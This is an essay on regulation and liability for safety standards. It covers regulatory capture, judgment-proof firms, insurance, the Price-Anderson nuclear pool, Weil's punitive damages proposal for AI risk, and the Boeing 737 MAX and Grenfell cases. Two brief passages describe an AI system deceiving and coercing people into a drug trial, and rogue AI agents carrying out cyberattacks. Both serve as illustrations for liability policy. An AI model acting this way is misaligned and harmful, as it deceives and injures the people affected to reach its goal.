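# Government regulation and industry freedom in setting safety standards: how too little and too much oversight fail

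## What is being balanced when safety standards are set?

A safety standard is a stated requirement that a product, plant or activity must meet to count as acceptably safe. Lifts, aircraft engines, baby food and, more recently, artificial intelligence systems have them. Meeting a standard costs money, and some standards stop an activity altogether. Whoever sets one therefore has to weigh the harm the activity might do against the benefits people lose if the standard blocks it or makes it more expensive. Governments and firms both weigh these, and they often disagree about who should make the final decision.

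The usual case for government regulation starts with externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who are not party to an activity. A paint factory's customers and workers choose to deal with it, but the family downwind breathes its solvent without having agreed to. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, treat every firm as producing both the goods it sells and side effects that reach the rest of society. Left alone, firms tend to produce too few good side effects and too many bad ones. An externality is catastrophic when it is a small chance of harm to outsiders so large that the firm could never pay for it. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, also list other reasons to regulate: coordination failures, risks to a whole system, and information that one side of a bargain lacks.

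### Who writes a standard, and who checks it

Safety requirements are often written in layers, each by a different body. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Six years later the US Congress ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency for workplace safety, to finalise rules for plants that handle dangerous chemicals. The agency issued its rule in 1992, requiring thousands of companies to write their own operating procedures.

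Technical standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), write many more standards. Trade associations add codes of practice, which help small firms that cannot work out alone how to satisfy a general rule. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quote ISO's definition of a standard as a document that rests on consensus and has been approved by a recognised body. A company's private rulebook does not meet that definition, but it is a standard in the wider sense of any stated requirement, whoever wrote it, which is the useful sense for safety.

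Checking that a product meets a standard is a separate job, which the maker, the buyer, an independent body or a government inspector can do. In the scheme that StandardsPortal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches* sets out, a manufacturer may test and inspect its product and declare that it conforms, but only a third party can certify it. Another third party may then accredit the certifier, which means checking that the certifier is competent. None of these checks helps if the standard misses the danger. In an example from Carnahan and Phelps, a standard for a coffee pot covers only the electrical safety of the cord, so the heating element goes unexamined.

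Most firms, like most drivers, are subject to both advance regulation and liability. Advance regulation consists of rules that bind a firm before any harm has occurred, such as licences, tests and inspections. The driving test is a familiar example, since the state requires learners to prove some competence before it licenses them. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. For example, a driver who reverses into a neighbour's wall must pay for the damage.

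Under self-regulation, firms or their association write and enforce standards without legal compulsion. American advertisers do this for honesty in advertising through the National Advertising Division. Under co-regulation, firms or private bodies still write the standards or check compliance, but the government can compel and punish. American stockbrokers, for example, must belong to a private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which makes and enforces rules under a federal agency's supervision. Delegation is narrower, because the regulator still sets the standard and hands only part of the checking to the regulated firm or a private body. The British government does this when it authorises ordinary garages to carry out the yearly roadworthiness test on cars.

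### Three forms of rule

A safety rule, whoever writes it, can apply to a firm's work at three stages, which Coglianese and Lazer identify as planning, acting and output. A prescriptive rule, which they call technology-based, governs acting by requiring a specific part or step. A performance-based rule governs output by setting a limit that the firm can meet by any means. A management-based rule governs planning by requiring the firm to write and follow a safety plan that covers specified topics.

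A safety rule can prescribe a product's design or set a limit the product must meet. A rule that a water pipe must be copper, of a given gauge and diameter, is prescriptive, and a manufacturer with a better pipe in stainless steel may not sell it. A performance rule requires the pipe to withstand a given pressure, with a test to prove it, and leaves the material open. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance rules where possible because such rules hinder new designs less.

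A safety rule that sets an outcome can define it loosely or precisely. In *Performance-Based Regulation*, a report on a workshop of officials and researchers, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2002) compare two rules about vegetation beside a railway. One requires that it not become a fire hazard or block the view; the other requires that it stay at least three feet from the track. Anyone can check the three-foot rule with a tape measure, but the railway and the inspector can disagree about what counts as a fire hazard.

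The harder problem with performance rules is measuring performance. A monitor can measure what leaves a smokestack continuously, but reactor meltdowns are so rare that a regulator who wanted data on them would have to wait for one to happen. Regulators then have to predict performance instead, typically with computer models, and may end up dictating how the firm must build the model. That brings back much of the rigidity that the performance rule was supposed to remove. Some people at the workshop thought prescriptive rules might be better where the risk is high and engineers already know what works. Several others favoured performance rules in the vast majority of situations but admitted that there was little empirical evidence for this preference.

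The American rule for meat and poultry plants, which dates from 1996, is an example of a management-based rule, the least familiar of the three types. The firm draws a flow chart of its process and lists what could contaminate the food at each stage. It identifies the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It decides how often to check those limits and what to do when a batch breaches one, and it keeps records of all this. Government inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples. They do not approve the plan beforehand, but they can later find the firm in violation if the plan is inadequate or contaminated food leaves the plant.

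Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach works best where firms differ greatly and their outputs are hard to monitor. It leaves the thinking to the people who know the process. The drawback is that "good management" is vague and therefore hard to enforce, and an inspector has to judge whether a plan is serious or just paperwork that nobody uses.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, make the same case for AI. One general-purpose model may draft letters, write software and give medical information, and it changes with each round of training, so no regulator could specify the right design in advance or devise a single test for every use. They accept that narrow uses are different, since AI-assisted brakes can face the same test as any other brakes. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on fixed rules alone, but a weaker reason to think plans will suffice, because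 a regulator who lacks the knowledge to write the rule may also be unable to recognize a bad plan.

In practice, lawmakers mix the forms. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses outright, sets requirements for the statistical properties of certain training data, and requires makers of high-risk systems to run a continuous risk-management process. American railway regulators set a performance standard for how carriages survive a crash and prescribe a routine for inspecting trains.

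### Strict rules and enforced rules

Regulation can be "heavy" or "light" in at least two ways. Strictness is how much a rule requires, and enforcement is the chance that somebody detects a breach, together with the penalty that follows. For example, drivers can ignore a strict 20 mph limit in a village with no police, but not a mild 70 mph limit on a motorway with cameras every mile.

Both combinations occur in serious industries. US airlines must inspect their aircraft on a demanding schedule, yet a US Department of Transportation report found that in 2006 and 2007, managers at the Federal Aviation Administration let Southwest Airlines fly 46 aircraft that were overdue for safety inspections. Meat inspection has had the opposite problem. Federal law requires inspectors to be present continuously in American meat plants, but they traditionally checked carcasses by looking at them and smelling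 them, so they could enforce the standard perfectly and still miss most bacteria.

The distinction matters to a firm because the expected penalty for breaking a rule depends on both the size of the fine and the chance of being caught. If a breach carries a $1 million fine and inspectors catch one breach in a hundred, breaking the rule costs $10,000 on average. A $50,000 fine with a 50% chance of detection costs $25,000 on average, so it is the stronger deterrent. A complaint that an industry has "too much" regulation could therefore mean that the rules are too strict, inspections too frequent or penalties too high, and each problem needs a different remedy.

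### Whose interests the regulator serves

The central thesis of Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then benefits from it. On this view, the regulator is usually not the neutral party described so far, doing its best with limited information. Firms have good reason to seek the use of the state's power to compel people, which they lack themselves. They may want subsidies, fixed prices, or rules that hold back a rival product. Above all they want control over who may enter the trade, because otherwise a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

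Stigler argues that voters tolerate this because each loses only a little and has little reason to study the matter, while the industry has a great deal at stake. The result is usually called regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase never appears in Stigler's article.

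Stigler's evidence closest to safety concerns truck weight limits. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. This distinction has no obvious connection to protecting roads. Stigler also compared the states and found looser weight limits where railway journeys were longer and trucks threatened the railways less. Carrigan and Coglianese are not persuaded by the comparison, because thinly populated states would have both longer railway hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger. A regulator who cared only about the public might therefore have chosen the same limits. They add that Stigler's "as a rule" is too strong. Industries fought the environmental rules of the same era and often lost, and within a few years of the article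 the US government was dismantling the barriers to entry that Stigler had described.

The tendency toward regulatory capture can make a standard looser or stricter. A captured regulator may go easy on the firms it oversees, or it may keep expensive rules because established firms can bear the cost and newcomers cannot. Such rules can favour established firms even when the regulator acts in good faith. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that large companies can bear the burden of proving a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, even if the requirement is good for health on balance.

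### Two ways to be wrong

Even an honest regulator with plenty of inspectors will sometimes approve dangerous products and reject safe ones. Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other, and only a better test reduces both at once. If 10 of 100 new products are dangerous, a test that catches eight of them and wrongly flags one safe product in ten will let through 2 dangerous products and block 9 safe ones. If the regulator then treats weaker signs of trouble as grounds for refusal, the test might catch nine of the dangerous products but flag three safe ones in ten, letting through 1 dangerous product and blocking 27 safe ones. The stricter standard stops 1 more dangerous product and blocks 18 more safe ones. Whether that is wise depends on how much harm the dangerous product would have done and how much benefit the safe ones would have brought.

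The public sees the harm from too little oversight more easily than the harm from too much. A patient injured by an approved drug can be identified, and has a doctor who can testify and probably a lawyer. When a patient dies while a useful drug is still under review, the death certificate lists the disease as the cause. The drug's maker knows what it has lost and will complain, but people discount complaints from companies. Officials therefore have more to fear from approving too much than from approving too little, and researchers have tried to measure the harm this pressure does. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar whose work Carvão and colleagues cite, made the related point in 1990 that vivid and politically prominent risks can draw too much regulation while duller ones get too little.

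Very rare catastrophes are an exception to this pattern. A wrongly permitted activity harms no one until a catastrophe harms a great many people at once. For decades, the safety record will look the same whether the regulator judged the risk correctly or was just lucky.

### A reference case

Suppose a firm's activity is worth $2 billion a year and carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people outside the firm.

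| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Value of the activity | $2 billion a year |
| Chance of the catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 million |
| Value placed on preventing one death | $10 million |
| Harm if it happens | $10 trillion |
| Expected harm (chance × harm) | $1 billion a year |
| The firm's assets | $20 billion |

The $10 million figure comes from how people trade money against small risks, and is not a price for any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of their own death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Multiplying by a million deaths gives the $10 trillion. It is open to dispute whether it makes sense to apply a figure for small individual risks to the death of a whole city.

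Expected harm is an average over many imagined years. In 9,999 years out of 10,000 the harm is zero, and in the remaining year it is catastrophic. Over any thirty years the chance that nothing happens is about 99.7 per cent, so it would be hard to distinguish this firm from a perfectly safe one by experience. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 would have to come from engineering analysis or expert judgement. If the catastrophe did happen, the firm's assets would cover one five-hundredth of the harm. Lawyers and economists call such a firm judgment-proof because its assets are smaller than the harm it may cause, so a court cannot make it pay in full. This weakens its reason to spend money on care.

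## Is the threat of lawsuits enough to make firms careful?

A delivery company that expects to pay for every cyclist its vans injure has a reason to train its drivers and repair its brakes, and no official has to tell it how. Liability handles many everyday risks this way. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) asked when to rely on liability and when to regulate in advance. His answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

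Firms usually know their own work better than officials do, which favours liability, because it lets the company choose its precautions and makes it pay if it chooses badly. But sometimes the state knows more. A small workshop may not know that a solvent causes cancer twenty years later, while a government laboratory that follows thousands of workers can find out. Liability also tends to cost less to run, because inspectors have to visit safe and dangerous firms alike, whereas courts look only at firms that may have hurt somebody. Shavell (2012) modelled this saving and suggested that it explains why courts examine a firm's conduct in more detail than inspectors do.

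The other two considerations favour regulation. If a factory's smoke shortens 10,000 lives by a few months each, few of the victims will know it and fewer could prove it, so the factory has little reason to fear a lawsuit. Lawsuits also do little to deter a firm that cannot pay damages, even if it is certain to lose. Shavell thought existing practice broadly sensible on these grounds, since societies leave ordinary accidents mostly to the courts and directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. He also saw a case for using liability and regulation together. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) assumes that regulators lack the information to set exactly the right rule, and that liability deters firms less when they might avoid a suit or be unable to pay.

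The firm in the reference case knows its own process, a court would have only one defendant to examine, and after a million deaths somebody would certainly sue. Its only problem on these counts is that it is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the damages.

### The firm that cannot pay

Someone with $30,000 can lose no more to a $100,000 judgment than to a $30,000 one. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this limit can lead firms to take too little care. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and H the harm an accident causes. The expected total cost to society, x + p(x)H, is smallest when the last dollar spent on care prevents a dollar of expected harm. But a firm with assets A, smaller than H, can lose no more than A. If it cares only about its average result, it minimises x + p(x)A instead, so it stops adding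 precautions too early, and it takes none if its assets are small enough.

Suppose the reference firm could halve its risk, from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 20,000, for $100 million a year.

| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $10 trillion | $20 billion |
| Expected yearly loss without the precaution | $1 billion | $2 million |
| Expected yearly loss with it | $500 million | $1 million |
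| Yearly saving | $500 million | $1 million |
| Yearly cost of the precaution | $100 million | $100 million |

The firm declines to take the precaution, although the benefit to society would be five times the cost. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $2 trillion in assets. This calculation counts only the incentive from the threat of lawsuits, which is worth $1 million a year. It leaves out other reasons for care, such as a manager's conscience or the fact that they live near the plant.

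Firms with few assets are also tempted to take on activities they should avoid. If this activity were worth only $300 million a year, it would cost society more than it was worth, with or without the precaution. Its owner would still go ahead, expecting to lose only $2 million a year in court.

A firm's incentive to be careful depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell finds that negligence gives a poorly funded firm a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care removes its liability instead of just making it less likely. For the reference firm, the improvement is trivial. Even if the precaution guaranteed victory in court, it would save the firm $2 million a year instead of $1 million.

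Shavell reviews several remedies and finds a drawback in each. The state could require a minimum level of assets, but that would shut out firms that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. In this example it would shut out every firm, because none has $10 trillion. The state could instead order the precaution directly, if the regulator knows enough to choose it, but the firm would still pay nothing for the $500 million of expected harm that remains. The activity would therefore be allowed even though its $300 million value is less than that harm. Prison frightens managers whose companies have nothing left to lose, but it is an expensive punishment for society.

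### Making the firm buy insurance

Compulsory insurance looks more promising, since it puts an insurer's money behind the firm's. At a fair price, full cover for the reference firm would cost $1 billion a year. The precaution would cut the premium to $500 million, so the firm would spend the $100 million to take it. The firm would also have to consider whether the activity was worth its full cost.

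This assumes that the insurer can see the firm's precautions. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory cover tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe their level of care, but less careful otherwise. His earlier paper gives the example of an electricity company worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. The insurer can check that a safety device is installed, but perhaps not how well the company trains its operators. Once insured, the company no longer risks even its own $200 million by skimping on training.

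A more basic obstacle is that nobody sells $10 trillion of cover. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, put the usual ceiling at around $10 billion. A fair premium for $10 billion of cover would be $1 million a year in the reference case, and the precaution would cut it by $500,000.

The ceiling is currently far lower for AI. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, offers a policy against errors by AI models with a limit of $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of a specialist AI insurer told the newspaper that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic, one of those developers, warns in its stock-market flotation papers that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate"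 may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

Insurers worry less about one large claim than about thousands arriving together. A broker cited in AI Central's *The coverage gap* thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. A fault in a model that thousands of companies use would be harder to absorb, because insurers rely on most of their customers not having accidents on the same day. Many insurers are withdrawing coverage for AI. Standard wording that excludes generative AI from ordinary business liability policies came into use in January 2026, and by the middle of the year insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

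Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds to fill part of the gap. Investors put up money in advance, collect interest while nothing happens, and lose their capital if the disaster comes. These bonds could attract investors who would never run an insurance company, though it is hard to imagine them putting up trillions. Insurance also cannot replace liability. A liability policy pays what the firm legally owes, so a firm that nobody can sue has little to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned California's advisers on AI policy against expecting insurance to work alone.

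### The nuclear pool

American nuclear operators have faced a version of this problem since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that reactor owners accept all liability to the public and must waive most of their legal defences after a severe release. In return, the Act caps what they owe.

Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance, the most available. If the damage exceeds that, every large reactor in the country contributes an equal share of up to $158 million, regardless of where the accident happened. With 95 reactors contributing, the insurance and contributions total $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a permitted 5 per cent surcharge. Congress would decide whether to pay anything beyond that, and where to find the money.

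The scheme has worked so far as a way of compensating victims. No American accident has exhausted the first layer, and the most expensive, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in payments. A worse accident would strain the scheme. Reactor owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so a full contribution could take over six years to arrive. The 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion in damage to the Japanese public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. If a similar accident struck three reactors at one American site, liability would be capped at $47.8 billion.

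As a way of making operators careful, the pool is weak. An operator with one reactor, whose accident emptied the pool, would owe it about $166 million, the same as an operator a thousand miles away that had done nothing wrong. The insurer can charge a riskier site more, but there is not much premium to adjust: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives an average of about $1.1 million for a single-reactor site in 2025. If the reference firm belonged to a pool on these terms, halving its risk would save it about $8,300 a year in expected contributions, plus whatever its insurer took off the premium. It would have less reason to be careful than it had with no scheme at all. (A real operator would also lose its reactor, which may worry it more.)

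Critics call the cap a subsidy, while supporters reply that victims get money faster and more surely than they would through ordinary lawsuits. Both may be right. The Act leaves prevention mostly to licences and inspections, and in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil objects to copying it for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make the most capable AI systems safe, so capping developers' liability would remove a pressure that nothing else replaces. CSIS, a Washington research institute, nevertheless recommends in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that Congress prepare a federal backstop on the Price-Anderson model for AI losses too large for private insurers. Its proposal also includes licensed independent bodies to verify safety, and depends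 heavily on how well they could do so.

### Charging for the near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil claims that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore proposes making developers pay for the risk of such a disaster before one happens. When a smaller accident looks as though it could easily have been far worse, he wants courts to award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' own losses, for the uninsurable risk that the developer ran. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a fixed formula for such awards.

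His example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. That sum is divided among the 100 victims, so each receives another $20 million.

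In the reference case, expected harm is $1 billion a year, and the firm's own assets cover only $2 million of it. Courts would have to collect the rest through damages for smaller accidents. Whether they could do so depends on how often those accidents happen. The table assumes that the precaution halves the risk of catastrophe and leaves the number of smaller accidents unchanged.

| Smaller accidents | Punitive award without the precaution | Award with it | Yearly saving to the firm |
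|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | $10 billion | $5 billion | $500 million |
| Once in 100 years | $100 billion | $50 billion | Nothing |

The proposal works if an accident happens every ten years, because the firm can pay the award out of its $20 billion and the precaution now saves it as much as it saves society. But if an accident happens every hundred years, the firm goes bankrupt whether the court demands $100 billion or $50 billion, so it gains nothing by halving the risk. If the precaution also halved the number of smaller accidents, it would save the firm $100 million a year, exactly what the precaution costs.

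Weil acknowledges this limit in *Your AI Breaks It?* He calculates that if 1,000 "warning shots" come before each catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If only ten do, punitive damages probably cannot deter the most extreme risks. The reference firm would need 500 warning shots per catastrophe, or one every twenty years.

One of his replies is that accidents need not happen for lawsuits to work, because a firm that expects to pay for them will take care beforehand. This answers the objection that courts would have to wait for a disaster, but it does not help with rare accidents. The expected payment is the award multiplied by its likelihood, so a firm that can lose $20 billion once a century expects to lose at most $200 million a year. He also suggests that even if one system gives no warning, a very similar one might.

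Another reply is to add compulsory insurance, with the required amount rising as systems become more dangerous. A developer that dismisses the risk would then have to persuade a more cautious insurer. This would extend the scheme's reach a little. If $10 billion of cover included punitive awards, the reference firm could pay for accidents as rare as one in thirty years. The insurance market described above suggests that the scheme could not reach much further.

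A firm might also learn to prevent the small accidents and leave the large risk alone. Weil's scheme would give it a strong reason to try, because a cheap fix that stopped every ten-year accident would save the reference firm $1 billion a year in awards without making the catastrophe any less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger and proposes making the award depend heavily on how much the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the large risk. This seems right in principle, but the court would have to estimate that reduction, which is another number nobody knows.

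Weil thinks juries need only roughly estimate the harm a catastrophe would have done had it happened, as long as they do not consistently err in one direction. He points out that regulators need an estimate too, and must make it earlier, before an accident has revealed how the system fails. He makes the same objection to a yearly tax on risk, though such a tax would have the great advantage of not depending on an accident. Every tonne of carbon dioxide can be taxed equally because it does the same damage, but two AI systems of equal size may differ greatly in danger.

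American law is a further obstacle, because punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness and courts have been reluctant to let them exceed ordinary damages by a large multiple. In the drug trial the multiple is 200. Weil told AXRP that courts were unlikely to change the doctrine on their own, so he looks to legislatures. He also wants strict liability for advanced AI, because a developer that follows standard practice will usually defeat a negligence claim even when that practice is inadequate. The law already imposes strict liability on people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, replies that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it raises the cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth to them.

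If warning shots turn out to be rare, even Weil, the leading advocate of liability, would consider requiring government approval before release, as the United States does for drugs.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several AI liability laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would expose developers to both negligence and strict liability claims and would void contract terms that unreasonably limit their liability (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). The earlier AI LEAD Act, which has Senate sponsors from both parties, would apply product liability law to AI (McCarty, *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI*, 2026). On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat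 rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

Making lawsuits easier to win would help injured people who might now lose in court, provided the developer could afford to compensate them. It would not change the calculations in the reference case, which are already based on victims always winning.

Criminal penalties might change firms' incentives. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly in response to cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. Courts can impose a prison sentence even when a company has too little money to pay damages, but prosecutors must first prove a crime, which may be difficult when the developer did not intend or foresee what its system did.

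Senators have also discussed a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable steps against harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were meeting it. Despite its name, the duty would work more like advance regulation than a lawsuit, because the government could demand proof before anyone was harmed.

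## What has happened where oversight was light?

American aircraft makers have to prove that a new design is safe before airlines can fly it. The value of that proof depends on who examines it, and Boeing did most of the examining for its own 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Official inquiries into those crashes, the fire at Grenfell Tower in London and the loss of the Titan submersible each looked at who wrote the safety standard, who checked it and what people knew beforehand. All three are commonly blamed on light regulation, which took a different form in each case.

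### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety standards for American aircraft and is responsible for checking that each design meets them. It has delegated part of this work for more than fifty years, as do regulators in other countries. The people who know most about a new aircraft usually work for the company that designed it. The FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to the View from the Wing blog post *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*.

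Under a scheme the FAA had fully in place by 2009, Boeing appointed about 1,500 of its employees as the FAA's representatives. Their job was to judge Boeing's designs on the government's behalf, but Boeing paid and supervised them. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers, or about one for every 60 representatives.

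The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle at which its wings met the air, but MCAS relied on only one of them. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. It pushed the nose down more than twenty times on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, and four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March.

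Boeing had evidence of the danger six years before the first crash. In November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and he described the result as "catastrophic". The response time assumed in federal guidance is four seconds or less. At least four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this test. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them did.

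Boeing also played down how new the software was. In June 2013 its employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the FAA's representatives accepted this description. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speeds. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed to the removal learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

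Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots moving from the older 737 to the 737 MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or at least $391 million if Southwest bought them all. The FAA's penalties were much smaller. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to resolve 13 FAA enforcement cases about other problems, and up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement.

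Some of the representatives raised the right questions, but only inside Boeing. In 2015 one asked whether a single failed sensor could set off MCAS. In 2016 one raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about what would happen if the software activated repeatedly. Colleagues discounted these concerns, and the FAA never heard of them. The delegation scheme made this more likely because it put Boeing managers between the representatives and the FAA's engineers, partly to save the engineers time. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had experienced "undue pressure".

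In at least one case, a representative did not enforce a clear rule. Boeing discovered in August 2017 that a light meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the MAX fleet. The light was part of the approved design, so every aircraft had to have a working one. The representative accepted Boeing's plan to leave the repair until 2020, and the company delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault before the Lion Air crash.

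The most important missing check was an independent study of how the redesigned MCAS would behave if a sensor failed. Boeing did not repeat its own failure analysis after the redesign. The FAA had originally kept the review of MCAS safety documents for its own staff, but later delegated that too. A panel of aviation authorities commissioned by the FAA concluded that if the agency's specialists had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have seen that it could overpower the pilots' other controls.

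Government review does not always catch safety flaws. When batteries on Boeing's 787 caught fire in 2013, accident investigators found that the FAA had reviewed the company's safety assessment and missed its main flaw. FAA managers also overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on other questions, which is why the House committee spoke of regulatory capture. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification of the 737 MAX had followed the rules. The committee replied that the rules must be flawed if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

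The case also poses a problem for the theory of liability. Boeing could pay damages, since its gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion, and it stood to lose far more from a grounded fleet than from simulator training. But the theory treats a firm as one person who knows the risks and weighs the costs, and the threat of a lawsuit cannot make a manager weigh a risk that nobody has told him about. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the MCAS redesign, told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had found its failure catastrophic.

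### Giving Boeing its authority back

The FAA took back one part of the delegated work. From November 2019, its own inspectors issued the airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX. This certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. In February 2022, they began doing the same for the 787 because of production faults. A law Congress passed in December 2020 dealt more directly with the failures over MCAS. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can act on the controls without the pilot, and gives the FAA a say over which of the manufacturers' employees represent it.

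FAA officials first tried to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again in August 2023. The transportation department's inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria and, for the 787, relied on only three inspections, according to View from the Wing. The attempt stalled after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

The next attempt to let Boeing certify its own aircraft was better designed, because the FAA could compare results. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported that production quality was comparable in Boeing's weeks and its own, and from 20 July 2026 it allowed Boeing to certify all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again.

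The comparison is useful, but Boeing knew which weeks it was responsible for and what it stood to gain from a good result. It is also weak evidence of whether the company can judge its own designs. MCAS was part of the approved design, so an inspector checking finished aircraft against that design would have passed it. Boeing still cannot approve the designs of its next two models, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, on its own.

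### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in a 24-storey block of flats in west London spread to the cladding on the outside walls and killed 72 people. A refurbishment the year before had covered the tower in panels of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin aluminium sheets. The foam insulation behind most of the panels could also burn.

Before the Grenfell Tower fire, English building regulations required the outside walls of a building to "adequately resist the spread of fire". The public inquiry found in 2019 that Grenfell's walls had not done so. The word "adequately" is vague, so builders relied on government guidance to interpret it. The guidance accepted panels rated Class 0, a rating based on tests of how the surface burned. An aluminium surface could do well in those tests whatever was behind it. In its final report of September 2024, the inquiry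 found the guidance inadequate and unhelpful and asked for an urgent review, as the law firm CMS notes in its summary, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report*.

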